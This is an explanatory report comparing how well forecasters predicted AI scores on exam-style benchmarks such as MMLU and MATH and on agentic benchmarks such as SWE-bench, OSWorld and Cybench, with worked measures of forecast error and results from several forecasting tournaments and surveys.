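# Forecast bias on AI knowledge benchmarks and on real-world agentic tasks

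## What separates a knowledge benchmark from an agentic task, and how is forecast bias measured?

Researchers track the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Since at least 2019, forecasters have estimated how well the best AI model will score on a given benchmark by a given date, sometimes in tournaments with prize money and sometimes in surveys. These estimates matter to AI developers and governments, some of which plan stronger safeguards for models above a certain level of ability and want to know how soon those models will arrive.

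Enough of these forecasts have come due for people to study their errors. AI has often done better than forecasters expected on exam-style benchmarks, while the record looks more mixed on tasks that call for tools, many steps or practical work. The kind of task may explain the difference, but testing this takes care because the tasks differ in more than one respect and reasonable measures of forecast error do not always agree.

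### Three kinds of target

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions with known answers, and only the final answer counts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One medical question concerns a 33-year-old man whose blood calcium is low after surgeons removed his thyroid gland and tied off several vessels in his neck. The model has to pick which of four damaged vessels explains the laboratory values, and it answers with a letter. Its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from educated guesses.

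In an agentic benchmark, a model acts over many steps with tools, and the score depends on the result. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws 2,294 tasks from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A typical task has a 195-word description of a problem and a codebase of about 3,010 files and 438,000 lines. The model must find the relevant lines and write a patch. The programmers' own fixes changed about 33 lines on average. A program then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the original fix, and a median of 51 others check that the patch has not broken something else. Forecasters usually work with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems that human annotators have checked for errors.

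Whether SWE-bench is agentic depends partly on how it is run, because its items don't require a model to work in steps. In the first runs, Jimenez and colleagues used a search routine to select files, gave them to the model and collected a single patch. The model could not run any code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Later entries came from agents that could open files and run code between attempts.

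An agentic task need not be long, either. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets models 369 tasks on a real computer desktop. The model receives a view of the screen, issues a mouse or keyboard action, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit of 15 steps. A script then checks the state of the machine. Computer science students who had never seen the tasks needed a median of 112 seconds, and a hard exam question can easily take longer. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), has 108 much longer workflows, such as filing an expense claim from messy receipts, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. One leading model averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps on the original.

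A practical outcome is a result measured outside any benchmark, such as success in a laboratory trial, time taken at work or company revenue. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Assessors judged each task without knowing the participant's group. For the cell culture task, success meant growing human cells through three successive transfers with more than 85% of them alive.

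Trials of this sort measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Uplift can be a difference or a ratio. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. Only nine people finished, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial's main result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

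The cell culture task differs from the thyroid question in at least five ways. It takes weeks instead of minutes. It requires tools. The participant can see from dying cells that something has gone wrong, whereas a model taking an exam gets no feedback until the end. Scoring requires a laboratory and a blinded assessor. Finally, a person does the physical work, so the result depends on whether that person can get useful advice from the model and carry it out. Hong and colleagues make this last point about the Virology Capabilities Test, a prominent benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, noting that such tests leave out hands-on skill and how novices actually use a model. If forecasters do worse on one kind of target, any of these differences could be responsible.

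### The mixed cases

Several of the benchmarks forecasters care about most combine some features of an exam with some features of agentic work. These benchmarks are useful because they separate features that usually occur together.

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is on balance closer to a knowledge benchmark than to an agentic task. Each problem has one checkable answer, worth one point or nothing, and a model cannot find out whether its answer is right before submitting it. FrontierMath resembles an agentic task in that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model may also use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and run Python code, which lets it check calculations. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organisation addressed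 errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, correcting 135 and removing 12.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects 584 problems from programming contests. A judging system runs each program the model submits against hidden tests, much as SWE-bench does with a patch. In the main results, however, the model works without external tools and gets one attempt, which makes the test more like an exam. The setting makes a large difference. The paper rates OpenAI's o4-mini-high at 2,116 without tools, on a chess-style scale, and cites reports of ratings above 2,700 for the same model and its sibling o3 with a terminal and a search engine. The two figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different problem sets. Still, a forecaster who does not know which setting will count can be badly wrong without having misjudged the models.

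*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite mixture, with thoroughly agentic work and scoring as clean as MMLU's. It uses 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. The model types commands into a Linux machine, reads the output, and tries again until it extracts a secret string, which a program compares with an answer key. The first human team to solve the easiest puzzle needed 2 minutes, and the first to solve the hardest needed 24 hours and 54 minutes.

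| Test | Time for a person | Tools and feedback on the way | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One exam question | None | The right letter |
| FrontierMath | Hours to days for a specialist | Can run Python code | One exact answer |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | About 15 minutes for an easy problem, for a top contestant | None in the main results | Hidden tests of a program |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to almost 25 hours for the fastest team | Command line, with output after each command | Match with a secret string |
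| OSWorld | Median 112 seconds | New view of the screen after each action | Script that inspects the machine |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Median 1.6 hours | As in OSWorld, plus messages that arrive mid-task | About 27 checkpoints per task |
| Laboratory trial | Up to 39 sessions of four hours | Equipment, and living cells | Blinded assessors |

### Time horizon

Task length is the only difference with its own measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and updates a chart of results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds half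 the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

The calculation has three steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lays out. METR times people on each task, runs each model on it about eight times, and then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b × log₂ t)))

The 50% horizon is the t at which the inner bracket equals zero, which is 2^(a/b). At the 80% horizon, the bracket equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which gives t = 2^((a − 1.39)/b). The slope b therefore determines the ratio between the two horizons. With a hypothetical slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

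Time horizons are a somewhat imprecise scale for measuring forecast error. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the tasks behind the original estimates involved software or research. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new version of its task suite, the figures changed, though generally within the old confidence intervals. A harder problem is that the scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so two forecasters who are each wrong by a factor of ten may have made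 errors of quite different sizes.

### Where leading models stand in late 2026

Leading models now score higher than the reference experts on exam-style biology tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares several models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods such as virus isolation and tissue culture. All of them scored above the expert reference, with results from 48.3% to 61%. A raw percentage means little without a human score for comparison, and this comparison is rough because the experts answered only questions in their own specialities. Beam also ranked among the strongest models on the Virology Capabilities Test, but only on the questions without images.

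Agentic results depend heavily on the length of the task. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the short desktop tasks, but completed 20.6% of the longer workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*. That was the best result in June 2026, though newer models have come out since. The score also depends on the scoring rule, and rises to 54.8% with partial credit for each checkpoint. The agents mostly handled individual clicks and commands well, but lost track of a constraint, missed a message that arrived halfway through or skipped the final check.

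METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check still looks exponential. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can handle. He attributes this partly to selection, since a benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and those tend to be tidier than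 ordinary work. He grants that METR knows about this gap and has been trying to close it.

### Four ways to measure a miss

Here f is the forecast and y is the outcome, both as shares between 0 and 1. A plus sign means AI did better than the forecast (underprediction), and a minus sign means it did worse (overprediction).

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100 × (y − f) |
| Log-odds | ln(y / (1 − y)) − ln(f / (1 − f)) |
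| Percentile | F(y), the probability that the forecaster gave to results at or below y |
| Months early or late | forecast date for a given score − actual date |

In a hypothetical example, the best score on a benchmark is 20% on 1 January. A forecaster expects it to be 40% at the end of December, with an 80% interval from 15% to 65%. The score rises steadily and ends the year at 60%.

The error is +20 percentage points. In log-odds, it is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6), or about +0.81, so the actual odds of a correct answer were 2.25 times the forecast odds.

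The percentile depends on how sure the forecaster was. If the forecast distribution is bell-shaped, an 80% interval that extends 25 points either side of the middle implies a standard deviation of about 19.5 points. The outcome is then roughly one standard deviation above the forecast, at the 85th percentile. For a more confident forecaster with the same central guess but an 80% interval from 30% to 50%, the same outcome would be above the 99th percentile. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used this measure because it puts benchmark scores, chip performance and counts of research papers on one scale. Where a lower number meant faster progress, Prieto reversed the scale so that a high percentile always meant progress was underpredicted.

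Timing is the most ambiguous of the four. The score passed 40% at the end of June, six months before the forecaster's date, so the error is +6 months. The error can also be calculated from the outcome. A forecaster who expects 20 points of progress a year would have expected 60% after two years, but it arrived after one, so the error is +12 months. Both calculations are legitimate, so an error in months should be reported with the score the dates refer to. Real scores also jump when companies release models, so an error in months can depend heavily on release dates.

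Suppose a second forecast is 90% and the outcome is 97%. This miss is smaller than the first in points (+7 against +20) but larger in log-odds (+1.28 against +0.81). On the log-odds scale, reducing the share of wrong answers from the expected 10% to 3% is a bigger change than raising the score from 40% to 60%. Which scale is better depends on the purpose. Points show how far off the published score was, while log-odds are more useful for readers who think the last few questions on a test are the hardest to get right. Log-odds also prevent a benchmark near its ceiling from looking easy to forecast merely because little room for error remains.

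This stretching can exaggerate forecast errors when a benchmark has faulty questions. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless model will score about 95%. A forecast of 99% would be off by only 4 points, but its log-odds error would be −1.65, twice the size of the miss in the first example, entirely because of the faulty answer key. Epoch AI estimated that between 5% and 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are likely flawed.

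Some targets do not fit these formulas. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR, assigns 0 to the starting code and 1 to expert-level human performance. A model can score above 1, where log-odds are undefined. Revenue and time horizons also have no upper limit. The natural measure for these targets is a ratio or its logarithm.

### From one miss to a bias

Forecast bias is the average signed error over a set of forecasts, (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n, and a single error is very weak evidence of it. The forecaster in the first example missed by 20 points, yet the outcome fell inside the stated interval. Even a forecaster whose central estimates are perfectly calibrated will see AI do better than forecast about half the time. If the results were independent, five of these in a row would happen by luck only once in 32 times. Benchmark results for the same year are rarely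 independent, because one strong model can raise every score. Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with those on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying ability.

A larger set of questions allows a proper test. If forecasts are unbiased and their spread is right, outcomes should fall evenly across the forecast percentiles, with as many below the 10th as between the 40th and the 50th. Prieto ran this check on a tournament in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved. The outcomes as a whole did not depart significantly from an even distribution, but they tended to fall too high in some subjects and too low in others. An average bias near zero across all subjects can therefore hide opposite biases that cancel out.

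Coverage, the share of forecast intervals that contain the outcome, is a check on forecasters' confidence. A forecaster expects an 80% interval to contain the outcome four times in five. For a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025, Epoch AI calculated the coverage of the 80% intervals on each question. It was 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified, 86.6% for RE-Bench, 85.8% for OSWorld, 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70.0% for Cybench. On two non-benchmark questions, coverage was 73.0% for public concern about AI and 57.7% for the revenue of three AI companies.

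These percentages are limited evidence about whether forecasters are overconfident, because judging that takes many separate outcomes and the survey had only seven numerical ones. Between 111 and 149 people gave a usable interval on each question, but they were all guessing at the same event, so one surprising result makes many intervals fail at once. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss three or more of seven independent questions about 15% of the time. Coverage also doesn't show the direction of the errors, since a result above the interval counts the same as one below it. Forecasters can therefore have poor coverage because their ranges are too narrow, without leaning towards fast or slow progress.

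## How far did forecasters underestimate exam-style benchmarks?

The tournament that Prieto graded had enough questions to test for bias in either direction. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned it in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. Forecasters competed for prize money on questions with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto graded the combined forecast as it stood when each question closed.

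The 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 covered machine learning benchmark scores, computing power, counts of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that difference.

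Prieto notes that this is consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but he also gives three reasons to doubt that interpretation. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

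A more basic problem with using this tournament to compare exams with agentic work is that none of the four groups contains agentic tasks. A forecaster who expects too many papers hasn't necessarily misjudged whether a model can repair software. The benchmark group also mixes exams with image recognition and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

The forecasts were not very accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which spreading probability evenly over the whole allowed range earns zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% scored below zero. When forecasters expected too much progress, they tended to be badly wrong, with more results below the 10th percentile of their forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th. Earlier evidence did not suggest that forecasters underestimated progress. An analysis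 of 64 Metaculus questions on AI in 2021 found weak signs that they expected too much, and a smaller tournament from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no bias over 34 questions.

### Steinhardt's contest

The best-known misses come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The forecasters estimated the best published score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, were exams. MATH is a set of competition problems for high school students that Steinhardt's group had released. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise what happens in a video, and a version of the image set CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the model.

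| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

Results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals on the two exams but inside them on the other two benchmarks. This is closer to a comparison of knowledge benchmarks with agentic tasks than anything in the Metaculus tournament, although recognising videos and altered images is not agentic work.

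The size of the MATH error was due in large part to luck in timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%. If the paper had appeared a day later, the error would have been around −6 points, a modest overprediction instead of the contest's most famous underprediction.

The same crowd's longer-range forecasts, which don't depend on this accident, were too low. The crowd expected MATH scores of 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early, and by June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, almost 49 points above the forecast for that date.

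The underestimate was not limited to Hypermind's poorly paid forecasters. Their prize was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $80 each. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a forecast distribution could be, so some intervals were probably narrower than the forecasters wanted. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, who could draw any distribution they liked. Their forecast for the 2026 MATH score put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile. Steinhardt himself had found the Hypermind crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high.

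### What changed in the next round

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains how Steinhardt and his research group took about an hour in July 2022 to arrive at his forecasts for June 2023. MATH scores had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and continuing at that pace would give 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so he assumed 60% of the previous pace, which gave 71%. He also got 71% by listing ways to improve on Minerva and guessing how much each would add. He then raised his forecast to 73%, partly because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. For MMLU, he combined past progress of about 1.2 points a month with the gain from merging the strengths of two existing models, and settled on 82%.

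| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH (result 69.6%) | MMLU (result 86.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% (−3.4 points) | 82% (+4.4) |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% (−4.4) | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% (+5.5) | 72.5% (+13.9) |
| Metaculus, final | 76.3% (−6.7) | 86.6% (−0.2) |

Steinhardt (2023) graded the round in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overpredicted MATH and slightly underpredicted MMLU. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH did happen, but he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data and that a new record-holder might train on less mathematics than Minerva had.

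Steinhardt acknowledges that two results are too few to show that anyone is well calibrated. Whether his MATH forecast was too high or too low also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that set the record included a better way of choosing among many attempted solutions, which added about 10 points, but that method was trained on data the contest did not allow. If the result with that method had counted, MATH would have ended near 80%, and his forecast would have been about 7 points too low.

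The Metaculus crowd's final forecast clearly overpredicted performance on MATH, a pure exam. The final median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was 76.3%, and the result fell below the lower quartile of 70.7%. The final median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was almost exactly right, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the model behind the result, in March 2023, and the crowd presumably knew its score before the question closed.

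Hypermind allows the fairest comparison between years, because the platform was the same and the forecasts again had a little under a year to run. The error shrank from +37.6 to +5.5 points on MATH but grew from +10.4 to +13.9 points on MMLU, where it doubled in log-odds from +0.44 to +0.88. Steinhardt had written publicly that the MMLU forecast looked too low, since merging the two existing models would already give about 74.2%. Forecasters had almost another month to respond, but the result still fell far outside their distribution.

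A participant who commented on Steinhardt's grading thought Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI than others, and suspected that seeing current scores on the platform lowered their forecasts. They also wondered whether some forecasts were left over from the year before. If so, part of the repeated underestimate came from people who never updated, rather than from people who looked at new evidence and remained too cautious.

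### The 2024 and 2025 forecasts

Steinhardt does not appear to have published a grading of the contest's last two years, but a Metaculus question gives a minimum for the 2025 MATH result. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. A record can't fall, so under similar rules the best score in June 2025 must have been at least that high. The original Hypermind forecast of 52% was therefore too low by at least 43 points, or +2.8 in log-odds.

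The Metaculus forecast from July 2022 is a better test, since that crowd had already seen Minerva. It predicted 88% on MATH by June 2025, which was at least 6.8 points too low (+0.9 in log-odds). The same crowd's forecast for 2023, made in the same month, was too high. Seeing one large miss seems to have corrected the crowd's forecasts for the next year but left its forecasts three years out somewhat low. Metaculus closed the June 2025 question on June 29, 2025 and then listed it as awaiting resolution, so there may still be no official figure.

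### Superforecasters and experts

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument.

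The four AI questions that have resolved cover MATH, MMLU, the reading comprehension test QuALITY, and the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

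| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures presumably mean the chance of a score at least that high. Unbiased forecasts would then average around 50% over many such questions. The superforecasters were far below 50% on all three benchmarks. The experts were too low on MATH and MMLU, but their 43.5% on QuALITY was close enough to 50% that it was hardly a miss.

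The Olympiad is exam-style, though people must mark its proofs because an answer key is not enough. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI says its model followed the same rules as the human contestants, sitting two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Imagining a harder, tool-free version of the test therefore can't explain the forecasters' low probabilities, though these were forecasts of a single event.

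Forecasters in the tournament also updated after a miss. In the first stage, at about the time Minerva passed 50% on MATH, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on scores above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts considerably by the autumn, and at least one participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The increase was still too small, since the superforecasters gave the eventual MATH result a probability of 9.3%.

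There were signs of this before the questions resolved. Steinhardt reported that, in August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that results on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. If the Metaculus crowd had agreed with both groups, all four figures would have been near 5%. Steinhardt concluded that the experts had probably done better than the superforecasters, and later grading confirmed this. However, across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness was more specific to AI.

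General pessimism about technology does not explain the underestimates either, because both groups in the same tournament expected too much from green hydrogen (made with renewable electricity) and from machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters' median forecast for the price of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50.

Individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This result covers all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI benchmarks, so it is limited evidence about benchmark forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes it partly to how many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities that kept to their trends. The no-change rule would have done terribly on MATH. In autumn 2022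 it would have predicted 50.3% for 2024, but models were already more than 19 points above that in June 2023.

Trend extrapolation is a stronger alternative, but its accuracy depends on the method. Steinhardt's straight line for MATH overshot the 2023 result by 15.5 points. His version with a slowdown missed by less than 2 points, but it relied on a 60% figure that he chose by judgment, based on other benchmarks. In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to pool forecasts. Even so, the pooled forecasts did not clearly beat trend extrapolation across the 38 questions.

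### The expert panel of 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, an exam-like programming test. Earlier in 2025, Zheng and colleagues had found that the best model solved none of them.

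The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast almost five years early. The error for 2026 is at least +19 points, or about +1.1 in log-odds, because the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later problem sets.

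The percentages make the jump look smoother than it was. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems. When the survey opened, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. The median expert in effect expected a model to solve two in 2026, and GPT-5.2 soon solved five. The experts did underestimate the score they were asked to forecast, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how far they misjudged programming ability in general.

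The forecasts also varied widely around the median. The top quarter of superforecasters on the panel allowed for rapid progress, expecting at least 60% by 2030. It is too early to say whether their higher forecasts will be more accurate.

### Did the bias shrink?

Forecasters' one-year predictions for MATH clearly improved after earlier misses. Those who had seen Minerva were off by a few points in either direction for 2023, whereas the previous crowd had missed by almost 38. There is less sign that forecasters applied the lesson to other tests. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU got worse, and the LEAP panel made a large error on a new benchmark more than three years after the first misses. LEAP's panelists were mostly different people from the earlier forecasters, so this isn't evidence that particular forecasters failed to learn. It suggests only that knowledge of past underprediction, which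 was common by 2025 among people who follow AI forecasts, did not prevent more of it.

A new result on a benchmark can change forecasts for it a great deal. Among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 scored at the end of 2024. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*.

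Forecasters probably overestimated how well AI would do on one recent exam, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions in over 100 subjects. In March 2025 Metaculus opened a question on the highest score that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 64.6% at a point when 14 people had forecast, and Metaculus showed 55.4% when 24 had. The highest score on the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test, was 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026).

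Those medians were too high by 26 and 17 points compared with the dashboard. The larger error is −1.1 in log-odds, about the same size as LEAP's error on LiveCodeBench Pro but in the opposite direction. The comparison is provisional because Metaculus may count scores that the dashboard leaves out, and because only a couple of dozen people made forecasts.

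## How accurate were forecasts for agentic benchmarks?

The survey of 421 people allows a direct comparison between exam-style and agentic benchmarks because the same people forecast both for the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development. People could answer between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with both organisations.

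AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its own newsletter, and they did not represent the public or AI researchers in general. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People with these views should, if anything, overestimate progress, so an underprediction from them is more surprising than one from a sceptical group.

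### Results for the five benchmarks

Four of the survey's benchmarks were agentic, and FrontierMath was the exam-style comparison. The survey also included questions about company revenue, OpenAI's risk ratings and public concern about AI.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error (log-odds in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 on its own scale |
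| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points (−0.55) |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points (+1.03) |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points (+0.57) |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points (+0.03) |

On the three agentic benchmarks with percentage scores, actual scores exceeded forecasts by an average of 8.5 points, or 0.35 in log-odds. So these optimistic forecasters underestimated agentic progress and got the exam-style benchmark almost exactly right, which is the opposite of the contrast people often draw. But three benchmarks are very few, and without Cybench the average falls to 2.8 points and is practically zero in log-odds.

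Some results are also less certain than they appear in the table. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The 85.8% coverage it reported for OSWorld may predate this change. If so, the true figure is probably lower. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, although the question covered all seven. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, so the forecast of 1.1 may have been too low.

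### FrontierMath before and after o3

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24%, while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement (implying a forecast of around 11%) and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards (implying around 51%). The overall median of 40% falls between the two and doesn't represent either group very well.

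In log-odds, the earlier group's error was about +1.7, almost as large as Hypermind's error on MATH in 2022 and well above the survey's error on Cybench. The later group's error was about −0.4. If the survey had closed in mid-December, FrontierMath would probably have been its largest error, and the results would have looked like further evidence that people underestimate AI performance on exams. Roughly two thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered after the announcement, so the later group largely determined the median.

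The later group also had a misleading starting point. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI graded the question using its own tests, which tend to give lower scores. Its highest score for o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who added the right gain to 24% would therefore still have forecast somewhat too high.

An Epoch AI researcher made a similar mistake. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by December, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do both should have scored around 75%. He now thinks these levels do not separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thinks he gave too much weight to the jump from o3.

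### Why forecasters missed on the agentic benchmarks

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two common reasons for low numbers on Cybench. Some respondents wrote that the hacking puzzles were hard, and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking puzzles might attract scrutiny. Forecasters in this second group could have judged the models' abilities correctly and still given a number that was too low.

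Part of the Cybench error probably came from the survey. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score was 35% because they did not know the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% gives 72%, and adding the equivalent gain in log-odds gives 71%. Either forecast would have roughly halved the error. This assumes that respondents reasoned from the starting score, which not all of them did, but the incorrect starting score still makes the 20-point miss weaker evidence of a bias in forecasts of hacking ability.

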